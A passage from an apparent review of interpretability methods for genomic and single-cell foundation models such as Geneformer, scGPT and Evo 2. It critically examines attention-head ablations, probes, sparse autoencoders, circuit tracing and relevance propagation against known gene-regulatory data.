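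The check also showed that zeroing feed-forward layers 13 to 15 changed the model's internal states more than any other intervention, even though the score stayed exactly the same. Kendiukhov suggests that the model predicts responses through its value vectors and feed-forward layers rather than its attention patterns. The ablations don't support this, because removing the late feed-forward layers didn't change the score either.

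### The repetition in scGPT

The published paper adds an ablation of scGPT, which has 96 heads. Kendiukhov switched off either the 20 heads that best matched TRRUST or 20 random heads, then ran 100 cells from each of three tissues through the model. The score here measures how well attention recovers TRRUST links.

| Tissue | All heads in place | Change without the top 20 | Change without 20 random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
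|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | −0.039 | −0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | −0.046 | −0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.781 | −0.101 | −0.067 ± 0.045 |

This control is better than the one for Geneformer because Kendiukhov repeated the random removal with different sets of heads. Removing the top-ranked heads did less damage than the random average in immune and kidney cells and more in brain cells, but always within one standard deviation, so there is no sign that they matter more than randomly chosen heads. However, the random sets varied so much that the test would probably miss a moderate difference.

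The paper says that both models show the same lack of effect, but the table doesn't bear this out. Without its top 20 heads, scGPT lost more than a third of its margin over guessing in brain cells. (The paper is also inconsistent about this experiment, since its overview of which analyses covered which model marks this kind of ablation as not run for scGPT.)

In a second scGPT analysis, Kendiukhov dropped heads only from the average that produces the edge scores. Without the top 50 heads, the AUROC fell by only 0.002 to 0.003 from about 0.707. The remaining 46 heads matched TRRUST worst individually, yet their average recovered the links almost as well as the full average. One possible reason is that nearly all the heads favour the same genes, which would fit the earlier result with randomly rewired networks. Since the model itself ran unchanged, this analysis can't show which heads it uses.

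### The Toronto study

In *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models*, a preprint from June 2025, a team from the University of Toronto and three partner institutions correlated each head's attention scores for individual tokens with curated biological annotations of those tokens. They also used GPT-4 to summarise what each head focuses on. The team had released its data a month earlier under the title *What Do Genomic Transformers Attend To?* (2025).

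The team found that these associations arise during pretraining and shift when the model is fine-tuned. Tokenization also affects how interpretable the heads are, as the yeast study found for DNABERT and DNABERT-2. When the team removed heads, those strongly associated with a biological feature mattered more for the model's performance than uninformative heads in the same layers. The abstract gives the direction of this difference but not its size, so it can't be compared with the size of the changes in Geneformer.

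The design avoids two problems with the Geneformer experiment. Task performance depends on the model's final output, so every layer can affect it. The team also compared heads within the same layer, so the difference can't be due to how early or late a layer is.

The comparison with uninformative heads is harder to interpret. Some heads may do very little, for instance because they put most of their attention on a special token whose value vector is close to zero. If the uninformative group contains many such heads, removing almost any active head would have a larger effect, whether or not that head has anything to do with biology. A fairer comparison would use heads with outputs of similar size.

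An important head may also be mislabelled. Suppose a head in DNABERT attends strongly to TATA boxes, and removing the head makes the model worse at recognising promoters that contain them. The head might respond to the TATA box itself, or to any stretch rich in A and T. The correlation between attention and TATA boxes could be the same in both cases, as could the drop in accuracy and GPT-4's summary, which adds no evidence about what the head does. To tell the two apart, the team would have to change the DNA, for example by replacing TATA boxes with other sequences equally rich in A and T.

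The two studies also looked for different kinds of heads. Kendiukhov looked for heads that link a regulator to its targets, whereas the Toronto team looked for heads that attend to tokens with a certain annotation. A head in scGPT could favour transcription factors in general, and matter for the task, without linking any of them to the genes they control, so both studies could be right about the heads they tested.

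### Why removing parts one at a time can mislead

If two heads both pass on the information that a marker gene is active, and later layers need only one copy, removing either head alone changes nothing. Each head therefore looks useless, but removing both ruins the prediction. If the later layers instead need a different piece of information from each head, removing either one ruins the prediction. Each head then seems responsible for the whole effect, and the two separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

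The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with both cases. It averages how much each head improves the result when added, across every possible order of adding the heads. In both examples, each head gets half the credit. With 324 heads there are far too many orders to try, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of orders.

In language models, researchers have also found backup heads, which take over when another head is removed. They call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. The effect of removing a head can therefore be smaller than the head's contribution in the intact model.

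Kendiukhov measured how far the separate effects in scGPT are from adding up, using

$$R=T-\sum_i m_i,$$

where $T$ is the effect of changing all the parts together and $m_i$ is the effect of changing part $i$ alone. If $T$ is 1 and the separate effects add up to 0.2, then $R$ is 0.8, and most of the total comes from parts acting in combination. To allow for noise, Kendiukhov subtracted 1.96 standard errors from the size of $R$. With a standard error of 0.04, this would leave about 0.72.

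The result was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons across immune, kidney and lung cells, and its median was 0.725 of the total effect. Kendiukhov then asked what share of statements of the form "this part matters more than that one" could be certified despite such interactions. Under one assumption about the size of the bias, 6.7% could be certified, and with a bias at least three times as large, 0.3% could. In a simulation, Shapley values recovered the true ranking better than separate effects did, with a correlation of 0.789 compared with 0.412, but Kendiukhov acknowledges that the simulation had the theory's assumptions built in.

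These figures come from a different kind of intervention, in which the researcher replaces the activity of one part of the model with that part's activity from another run. They can't be used to correct the Geneformer results, but they are a reason to interpret those results more carefully. Even with a valid readout, finding no effect would show only that Geneformer can work without those 50 heads when the other 274 remain, and the intact model might still use them.

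In *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, Cho, Kim and Kim found a similar gap between whole layers in DNA models. They ran 8,008 single-letter variants from ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants, through the Nucleotide Transformer and Evo 2, and measured how far each variant shifted the embedding at its position in each layer. The layer whose shift was the best predictor on its own was not the layer that a classifier using all the layers depended on most. A layer can be the best single predictor and still be easy to replace, because its neighbours contain much the same information. The same could be true of an attention head that matches TRRUST well.

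### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

A quick first step would be to repeat the Geneformer ablations using only heads from before layer 13. If removing the top-ranked heads among them still did less damage than removing many random sets of heads from the same layers, layer order could not explain the difference.

A full test would have to measure something the model predicts. For example, researchers could hide a known target of a transcription factor in Geneformer's input and record the probability the model gives to the correct gene. They would then remove the heads that best link regulators to targets, and compare the drop in probability with the drops from removing hundreds of random sets of heads from the same layers with outputs of similar size. Replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero would make the later layers less likely to fail merely because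 they receive unfamiliar input.

To check for redundancy, the researchers should also keep the matched heads and remove the others in those layers. If the predictions hold up in both tests, the matched heads contain enough information to make them, but so do other heads. If removing the matched heads harms the predictions more than removing similar heads does, that would support the Toronto team's conclusion for Geneformer. If the harm is the same, Kendiukhov's conclusion that these heads are not special would also hold for the model's own predictions.

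Predicting a hidden target from its regulator requires only co-expression, so a bigger loss would still not show that the heads represent regulation. To test for that, the researchers could use a CRISPRi screen to choose two groups of genes that are equally active, equally variable and equally co-expressed with a transcription factor, but only one of which responds when the factor is silenced. Heads that represent something about regulation should matter more for predicting the genes that respond.

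## What probes and sparse autoencoders find inside the models

Geneformer and scGPT could have learned about gene regulation even if their attention weights contain little sign of it. Researchers can also search the embeddings in each layer. If they know what they are looking for, they can train a probe to detect it. Otherwise, they can use a sparse autoencoder, which splits embeddings into separate features that they then label.

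### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. For an embedding $h$, the probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the foundation model. Suppose a probe has to recognise transcription factors from embeddings of two numbers, and training gives $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-0.5$. A gene with the embedding $(1.5,\,0.5)$ has a sum of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that it is a transcription factor. A gene with the embedding $(0.2,\,0.9)$ has a sum of −1, which gives a probability of 0.27.

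A probe can score well on new genes for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned, so it needs controls. One is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Geneformer's embeddings have 1,152 numbers, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of a thousand genes. If the retrained probe still beats guessing on its test data, it is memorising, perhaps because the same genes appear in the training and test cells. Another control is to run the cells through an untrained copy of the model. Layers with random weights also pass on information about their input, so only the improvement over them comes from pretraining. A third is to train the probe on simple measures, such as each gene's average expression and variance, to check whether the embeddings add anything.

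Even a probe that passes all three controls may be detecting information that the model doesn't use. If the rest of the model uses only the first number of an embedding, a probe that reads the second number could be perfectly accurate, yet changing the second number wouldn't affect the output.

Probing of single-cell models goes back to at least 2024, when the workshop study *Identifying Biological Priors and Structure in Single-Cell Foundation Models* used linear probes to find where biological concepts appear inside the models Geneformer and UCE. It also used attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of successive layers into one but still ignores the value vectors.

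In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a classifier on the embeddings of Evo 2, a DNA model that learned from 9.3 trillion bases across all domains of life. The classifier predicts whether each base lies in an exon, a part of a gene that the cell keeps when it edits the RNA copy. They tested the classifier on eight species it had not seen, and compared Evo 2 with the Nucleotide Transformer and with Evo 1, an earlier model. Evo 1 is a useful control because it learned from bacteria and similar organisms, whose genes rarely contain the stretches that cells cut out. If its embeddings show where exons are, it is unlikely to have learned this from exon boundaries.

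### Gene pairs in the residual stream

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues*, used a probe to look for the regulatory links that attention had failed to reveal. For each of scGPT's 12 layers, Kendiukhov averaged a gene's embedding over 256 cells and measured how similar the averages for a transcription factor $f$ and another gene $t$ are:

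$$s(f,t)=\frac{(h_f-\bar h)\cdot(h_t-\bar h)}{\lVert h_f-\bar h\rVert\,\lVert h_t-\bar h\rVert}.$$

Subtracting $\bar h$, the mean over all genes, removes what the embeddings have in common. The probe then used the 12 similarities to separate TRRUST pairs from random pairs, with three random pairs for each TRRUST pair.

The most useful comparison starts from a strong baseline, which already includes each gene's expression statistics, the correlation between the two genes, and a score like that of GENIE3. Adding the embedding similarities improved the AUROC in all four datasets:

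| Tissue | Expression-based methods | With embedding similarities | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 0.540 | 0.625 | 0.085 |
| Immune cells | 0.670 | 0.698 | 0.028 |
| Lung | 0.576 | 0.604 | 0.028 |
| Lung, second dataset | 0.588 | 0.611 | 0.023 |

Shuffling the labels or the similarities removed nearly all of the gain in Kendiukhov's tests. The paper reports no control with an untrained model. Such a control would be informative because attention would mix the genes in a cell even with random weights, so genes that appear in the same cells could end up with similar averages.

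The gain held when either the transcription factors or the targets in the test pairs were new. When both were new, it shrank to about 0.001. The first lung dataset has 32,780 pairs, so a lack of data can't explain the drop. If regulators generally had embeddings closer to those of their targets than to those of other genes, a probe trained on one set of genes should work on another. The probe more likely learned something about individual genes, which helps as long as one gene in the pair appeared in training. Kendiukhov therefore recommends the method for re-ranking links among known genes, but not for predicting links between unseen ones.

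Other features of the embeddings identified which gene in a TRRUST pair was the regulator, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. The regulator in these pairs is always a transcription factor, so the probe only has to recognise transcription factors, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that it works this way. The result therefore does not show that the embeddings encode causal direction, since a published list of transcription factors would also identify the regulators.

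### How a sparse autoencoder splits an embedding

A single number in an embedding rarely corresponds to one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than its embedding has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, provided only a few are active at once. With two numbers, for example, three concepts could have the directions $(1,\,0)$, $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The embedding $(-1,\,1.74)$ is twice the second direction, so it can represent the second concept alone even though both of its numbers are nonzero.

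A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. The version that Kendiukhov used on Geneformer and scGPT computes

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-\mu)+b\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+\mu,$$

where $x$ is an embedding and $\mu$ the average embedding. The list $z$ is four times as long as $x$, but TopK keeps only its 32 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction. Training adjusts the tables to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$, by minimising $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. An older version has no fixed limit and adds a penalty for large entries in $z$ instead. Neither version receives any information about biology, and nothing in the training requires a feature to match a concept that a biologist would recognise.

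### The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained one autoencoder per layer of Geneformer and scGPT. The Geneformer embeddings came from 2,000 unperturbed K562 cells, and the scGPT embeddings from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. The autoencoders produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

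Kendiukhov presents the Geneformer total as at least 82,525 biological concepts stored in 1,152 dimensions. But that total adds up features from 18 layers, and Kendiukhov capped each layer at 4,608. Almost every slot was filled, so a larger autoencoder might well have found more. The paper also emphasises that 99.8% of the Geneformer features are invisible to singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. This is also mostly a result of the set-up, because Kendiukhov compared thousands of features per layer with only 50 such directions, and features that point in nearly unrelated directions can't all line up with so few.

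To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped more than expected by chance with known gene sets from five databases, including the Gene Ontology and TRRUST. For example, if 100 of 10,000 genes belong to a pathway, 20 random genes include 0.2 of them on average, and include four or more only about 4 times in 100,000. After correcting for the number of tests, Kendiukhov counted a feature as annotated if its overlap with at least one set was significant.

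By this standard, 45% to 59% of the features in each Geneformer layer and 29% to 34% of those in each scGPT layer have a label. Random groups of genes would get far fewer labels, but they are a weak baseline. Genes in the same pathway tend to be co-expressed, so co-expressed groups found without any foundation model should often pass the same test, though the paper doesn't report how many would.

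Kendiukhov then tested whether Geneformer uses the features by setting each of 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 to zero and running the remaining layers. The typical effect on the output was 2.36 times as large for genes covered by the feature's label as for all other genes. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because removing the features changed the output. But some extra effect on the labelled genes is expected, because the label comes from the genes that activate the feature most, and removing a feature directly alters only the positions where it is active. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, so the effect was not concentrated on the labelled genes. Kendiukhov attributes this to a shortcut in the experiment, which gave every gene the same expression value.

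### What the 6.2% result measured

The atlas is best known for the negative result that only 6.2% of transcription factors had a specific effect on Geneformer's features. To test this, Kendiukhov took K562 cells from a CRISPRi screen, with 20 cells for each of 100 silenced genes, ran them through Geneformer, and compared their layer 11 features with those of control cells. Silencing affected at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, and the average was 2.5 features per gene.

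Forty-eight of the silenced genes were transcription factors with targets in TRRUST. For each factor, Kendiukhov tested whether the top genes of the changed features overlapped with its TRRUST targets more than expected by chance. They did for three factors (6.2%), MAX, PHB2 and SRF. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

A factor passes only if its few changed features, with 20 top genes each, happen to include enough targets from an incomplete list, so the figure doesn't measure the share of regulatory links that Geneformer encodes. The test also didn't require the model to predict anything. It gave Geneformer cells that had already responded to the silencing and recorded how the model's features changed.

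The test also lacks an upper benchmark, which Kendiukhov could have set by applying it to the genes whose measured expression changed most in the same cells. If those genes also matched TRRUST for only a few of the 48 factors, the problem would be the TRRUST list or the small number of cells, and no model could have done much better. The lower benchmark is two or three matches, the number expected by chance among 48 factors at the usual 5% threshold.

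Kendiukhov repeated the test with an autoencoder trained on several tissues as well as K562 cells, and five factors (10.4%) passed. Because the improvement was small, Kendiukhov concluded that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the autoencoder. But none of the original three factors was among the five, which would also be expected if most of the matches were accidental. In that case, the test provides little evidence about where the limitation is.

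### Tracing effects from one feature to another

A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), removed features and recorded how features in later layers changed. The procedure subtracts only the removed feature's contribution from the embedding, so errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction don't affect the result. The model then runs its remaining layers, and the autoencoders for those layers measure the change in every later feature.

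Kendiukhov repeated this in 200 cells and divided each average change by its standard deviation. Two features counted as linked if the result had an absolute value above 0.5 and the change had the same direction in more than 70% of cells. This gave 96,892 links across four combinations of model, cells and autoencoder. Each link is a causal finding about the model, but the effect may be small. For example, if a feature drops by 0.001 on average with a standard deviation of 0.0005, the result is −2, which counts as a very strong link.

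The paper calls 65% to 89% of the links "inhibitory", meaning that removing the first feature lowers the second, so the first was supporting the second. Biologists use the word for the opposite case, where removing one gene raises another's activity.

About 53% of the links between annotated features in both models connect features that share an ontology term, or 69% with the multi-tissue autoencoders. Kendiukhov calls this far above chance but doesn't give the chance rate, which could be high because the analysis started from the features with the richest annotations. One of the highlighted links runs from a feature labelled nervous system development to one labelled endosome organisation (endosomes sort material inside a cell), and the two share 142 terms. When features have that many terms, sharing a single one is weak evidence that they are related. A better result is that 1,142 pairs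 of labelled processes appear in both models' links, compared with about 107 expected from random relabelling. So the two models have learned some of the same associations, which co-expression in their training data could explain.

The links predicted little about the effects of real perturbations. Kendiukhov converted them into 282,250 pairs of genes and checked whether silencing the first gene in K562 cells changed the second in the predicted direction. It did for 56.4% of pairs, and the predicted and measured effect sizes had a correlation of 0.038. Even 56.4% may not be better than chance, because chance agreement exceeds 50% when most predictions and most measured changes are in the same direction. For example, if 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, pairing them at random would give the right direction in $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$ of cases.

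### Finding the genes that switch a feature on

The atlas labels a feature by the genes where it is most active. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings of whole cells and looks for the genes that cause a feature, which it calls a concept, to activate. It studies scGPT and scVI, a smaller network that isn't a transformer, mainly on a dataset of about 592,000 immune cells.

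For each of ten cells that strongly activate a concept, they find the three most similar cells that don't activate it at all. They copy the expression of one gene at a time from each similar cell into the strongly activating one and record how far the concept's activation falls. If replacing one gene's value lowers the activation from 1.2 to 0.5, that gene scores 0.7. They then average each gene's scores over all the pairs of cells.

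Changing the top-scoring genes together reduced a concept's activation more than changing the genes with the largest differences in expression. The scores are therefore more faithful to the model than differences in expression, though they explain only what activates the concept, not how the model uses it. The method can also miss genes that matter only in combination, just as removing attention heads one at a time can miss heads that matter only together.

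Claye and colleagues then asked an immunologist to interpret 20 concepts and 20 individual neurons (single numbers in the embedding) from each model, without knowing which were which. The expert could interpret more of the concepts than the neurons, and an enrichment test based on the gene scores gave the same ranking. But for nearly half of the concepts, neither the expert nor the test produced an interpretation. The study is small, with one expert and 80 items, but most work on features doesn't include a blinded comparison with neurons.

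Incomplete ontologies are part of the problem. In the Gene Ontology version the team used, 270 of scGPT's 1,200 input genes and 5,113 of scVI's 8,000 had no biological process annotation. A concept built on such genes can't get a label, however meaningful it is.

### Sparse features in Evo 2

Even faithful attention maps would be a poor guide to Evo 2, because convolutions carry much of the information between positions. Sparse autoencoders can be trained on the embeddings alone, so they avoid this problem. Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked with Brixi's team, trained them on layer 26. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, the autoencoder turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. Brixi and colleagues report features for exon boundaries, transcription factor binding motifs, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial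 DNA.

A feature's label can be tested more strictly on DNA than on a list of 20 genes, because the label implies where along the sequence the feature should be on or off. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) tests HyenaDNA's features this way. It marks each letter of human chromosome 14 as inside or outside a known binding site, marks each feature as on or off at that letter, and calculates F1 from the agreement. With a similar approach, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that Evo 2's sparse features matched human genome annotations better than its raw embeddings did in 42 of 55 evaluations. F1 was above 0.7 in 26 of those. Training the autoencoder on mixed species or longer sequences improved the results.

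These matches are less surprising than they look if researchers searched all the features for the best one. Mukherjee explains in a blog post that the Evo 2 team started from a concept and searched for a matching feature, whereas the usual method starts from a feature and looks for a description. If the match scores of 32,768 features were normally distributed noise, the best would still be about four standard deviations above the average. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes its own features only as candidate associations because it selected and displayed them on the same data.

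*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the prophage feature on other genomes. The feature responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier based on Evo 2. That is a good result for a single feature learned without labels, but it also shows that "prophage" only approximately describes what activates the feature.

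### Whether an ontology label explains a feature

Labels on single-cell features are even less precise. One feature in the Geneformer atlas is labelled "B cell activation", although its autoencoder was trained only on K562 cells, which are not B cells. Its top genes include JAK1, a signalling gene that many cell types use. The label is the name of a gene set that overlaps with the feature's top genes, and it can't describe what the K562 cells were doing.

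The interpretation of one Geneformer experiment depends entirely on the label given to feature 3717 in the model's first layer. The atlas labels it a cell cycle feature, and its top genes, such as CDK1 and CDC20, are active in dividing cells. The circuit-tracing study labels what appears to be the same feature DNA repair. (The numbering seems to match, since both papers associate feature 2829 with MAPK signalling.) Removing feature 3717 strongly lowers a later feature for the kinetochore, the structure that attaches chromosomes to the machinery that pulls them apart. Kendiukhov interprets this as the model having captured how DNA damage stops cell division. Under the atlas's label, the same result means only that one group of cell-division genes supports another, as co-expression would predict.

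Claye and colleagues' results contain a similar ambiguity. For one scVI concept, the enrichment test returned "positive regulation of immune response", while the immunologist recognised a specific cell type, plasmacytoid dendritic cells, from the same list of genes, but noted that some of them didn't fit. The immunologist's label is more useful because it is easier to prove wrong. If it is right, the concept should be active in those cells and inactive in other immune cells.

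An ontology label begins to explain a feature when it correctly predicts how the feature behaves in data not used to choose the label. Researchers could test the "DNA repair" label for feature 3717 by running Geneformer on non-dividing cells with damaged DNA and on dividing cells with intact DNA. If the feature is active only in the dividing cells, the label is wrong.

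## Tracing single-cell predictions back to genes

A probe can detect a cell's type in an embedding without showing which genes that information came from. Attribution methods score how much each input gene contributes to one chosen output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied these methods to scGPT and to Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that read a cell as a list of gene names sorted by expression. They checked the scores for cell types against known marker genes. For perturbations, they built a simulated cell in which they knew every regulatory link.

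### Passing a score back through the network

Their main tool is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Kurth and colleagues used on DNABERT-2. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. It starts from one output, such as the score for "B cell", and treats that number as the total relevance. Each unit in the network then passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If unit $i$ has the activation $a_i$ and its connection to unit $k$ has the weight $w_{ik}$, its share of $k$'s relevance $R_k$ is

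$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

A unit's own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose a B cell score of 6 is the sum of 8 from one hidden unit and −2 from another. The unit that contributed 8 got three quarters of its input from gene A and a quarter from gene B. The unit that contributed −2 got half from gene B and half from gene C. Gene A then receives 6, gene B receives 2 − 1 = 1 and gene C receives −1, which again add up to 6. The negative value means that gene C counted against the B cell label. An attention weight can't show this, and it has the same value whether the score being explained is for B cells or T cells.

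Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the relevance preserve the total, including some that make no sense, so a correct total doesn't make the individual scores right. Attention is a difficult case because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (2024) gives half the relevance to each factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the result then depends on the order in which the numbers are multiplied. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 and 3 first, the 4 gets a relevance of 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets the 12. Yet setting any one of the three numbers to zero changes the output by the full 24.

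An older rule treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance through the values. You et al. found that this rule's scores agreed better with leave-one-out scores in the language model BERT, although AttnLRP does better on some other tests. No rule is best everywhere, so researchers have to test the scores on the model they want to explain.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this by altering genes once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, tracking the score of the predicted cell type each time. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall faster when the most relevant genes are altered first. The table gives the difference between the areas under the two score curves, and a higher value is better.

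| Model | LRP, attention weights fixed | LRP, AttnLRP rule | Integrated gradients | Attention rollout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | 1.198 | 1.283 | 1.160 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | 1.085 | 0.945 | 0.068 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| scGPT (blood) | 4.948 | 5.140 | −1.576 | 0.885 | −0.008 |

The studies of DNA models never compared attention and attribution on the same faithfulness test. Here attention did no better than a random order in both Cell2Sentence models, and far worse than LRP in scGPT. The comparison slightly disadvantages attention, because altering genes that count against the label raises the label's score, and rollout cannot identify those genes. Combining the attention weights with the value vectors might also work better. Integrated gradients nearly matched LRP on Pythia but was worse than random on scGPT, so the choice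 of attribution method matters as much here as it did for DNA.

### Marker genes and cell types

The cell-typing data consist of 61,350 blood cells, divided into four main types and 22 subtypes, and 61,250 brain-cell nuclei of seven types. The team trained a linear probe on each frozen model's last-layer embeddings and started LRP from the probe's score. The relevance scores therefore explain the model and probe together, and the model may not use the same genes for its own pretraining task.

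To compare the scores with known markers, the team ranked each cell's genes by relevance and calculated the average precision. This is the share of genes that are markers, from the top of the list down to each marker, averaged over the markers. If a cell has two markers, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

In every model, ranking genes by relevance recovered the markers far better than ranking them by expression level. But expression level is a weak baseline, because housekeeping genes are often near the top of that ranking. Ranking genes by how far their expression exceeds its average across all cells would be a harder baseline to beat. The team also chose the markers partly because they distinguished the cell types in this dataset, so any accurate classifier would be likely to use them.

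For blood subtypes, relevance agreed with the markers more often when the prediction was right. (The models made at most five errors each on the broader types, too few to compare.) Some of this difference could come from the cell and not from how the model reached its answer, because agreement is measured against the markers for the *predicted* type, and a mislabelled cell probably expresses fewer of them. A user might take weak agreement as a warning that a label is wrong, but simply counting the expressed markers might give the same warning.

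Closely related subtypes often share markers. Central memory CD4 and CD8 T cells, for instance, share CCR7 and IL7R. The team used an extension of LRP that scores combinations of genes to compare the relevance of shared markers with and without their interactions with the rest of the cell. Without those interactions, their relevance was close to zero. The team concludes that shared markers become informative mainly through their context, which makes biological sense. However, a cell has hundreds of other genes and the models have many layers in which to mix them, so two genes picked at random might also score close to zero by themselves. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random pairs.

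Attribution can also start from the embedding, with no cell type or other label chosen in advance. Genentech's *SIGnature* software package, based on work that Gold and colleagues published in *Nature Biotechnology* in May 2026, scores gene importance this way. It supports four models, including scFoundation and scVI. Genentech has computed scores for hundreds of studies, so a researcher can look up the cells in which a given set of genes matters most.

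However, a gene can change an embedding a great deal without changing a particular classifier's prediction. A high score therefore shows that the gene affects how the model represents the cell, but a separate test is needed to show whether it affects the predicted label.

### Early positions in Cell2Sentence

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also divided the first 200 genes of each Cell2Sentence input into ten groups of 20 and added up the relevance in each group. Most of the relevance fell on the earliest genes, and it declined steadily down the list, most steeply in the Gemma model. The list runs from the most to the least active gene, so the earliest genes may be the most informative, or the models may be taking a shortcut by relying on whatever comes first. The team writes that the pattern alone does not show which explanation is right.

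The relevance scores are also poorly suited to showing whether a model attends to the first genes because of their position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual rules assign no relevance to positional encodings, the signals that give a transformer each token's position. Pythia and Gemma apply these signals inside the attention calculation. The Gemma model's scores were computed with the rule that treats attention weights as fixed. If that model attends to the first genes only because they are first, the rule assigns the relevance to the genes themselves.

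*Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) tested the effect of gene order more directly by shuffling similar lists given to Ember-V1, a general text-embedding model. Shuffling all the genes that fit into the model's input lowered its performance moderately, which means much of the information lay in which genes were present. Shuffling only the top tenth caused a disproportionately large drop.

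Even a large drop would not prove a shortcut in Cell2Sentence, because gene order carries information about expression. A better experiment would move an uninformative gene to the front of the list. If the gene then received high relevance and the move often changed the predicted cell type, the model would be relying on position itself.

### A simulated cell with 128 genes

Nobody knows the complete regulatory network of a real cell, so the team simulated one. Each of its 128 genes has ten regulators, chosen at random, and each link raises or lowers the target with a strength between 1 and 3. The genes' activities $x$ change over time according to

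$$dx=(Ax+b+\gamma)\,dt+\sigma\,dw.$$

The table $A$ contains the links, $b$ sets the baseline, $\gamma$ is a push on one perturbed gene, and $\sigma\,dw$ is random noise. The entries of $A\gamma$ are the push's direct effects on other genes. Once the cell has settled, the total effect on average activity is $-A^{-1}\gamma$, which also includes effects that spread through intermediate genes.

In a chain of three genes, suppose R raises the activity of S and S raises the activity of T, each with a strength of 0.5, while every gene's activity decays at a rate of 1. Pushing R with a strength of 1 raises the average activity of R, S and T by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. T changes even though R has no direct link to T.

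The team trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million unperturbed simulated cells. They then joined it to STATE, an Arc Institute model that predicts how a set of control cells will look after a perturbation, and trained the combination on about a million perturbed cells and 5 million more controls. The combined model was a middling predictor. Its predictions were usually closer to the correct perturbation than to any other, and it beat a simple baseline (always predicting the average perturbed cell) on the 20 most affected genes. Over all genes, however, its error was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for the baseline.

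LRP gave two kinds of score for each perturbation. Perturbation relevance is the contribution of the input that names the perturbed gene, and gene relevance is the contribution of that gene's normal expression in the control cells. The team compared both with the direct links, the signs of those links and the total effects.

Gene relevance recovered the direct links modestly, but it did not recover the signs or the total effects. Its scores matched the true network better than they matched any of 999 randomly rewired networks, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 rewirings. This p-value does not measure how close the match was.

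LRP might have missed links that the model used, but another result makes this unlikely. The team also masked the perturbed gene in the input and recorded how the predictions changed. These changes, too, resembled the true network barely more than they resembled the rewired ones. The model apparently made little use of the regulator's own expression level in its predictions.

Perturbation relevance did about as well as the model's predicted changes in expression on all three measures. It was also reasonably faithful to the model. Removing the perturbation input nearly eliminated the model's ability to predict the pattern of response, and the sizes of the resulting changes had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the relevance scores. But the measured differences between perturbed and control cells matched the network much better than anything derived from the model, so the data contained far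 more information about the links than the model had learned.

Relevance was more useful for judging individual predictions. For each perturbation, the team calculated what share of the total relevance fell on the perturbation input. This share had a rank correlation of 0.897 with prediction quality, or 0.666 after adjustment for the size, spread and sparsity of the predicted changes. A user could calculate the share without knowing the right answer, so it might help to identify unreliable predictions. Strong perturbations could account for part of the correlation, since they are easier to predict and may also draw more relevance. Adjusting for the *predicted* size only partly removes this effect. The result also comes from one model, tested on perturbations it had seen in training.

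### What the rewired networks rule out

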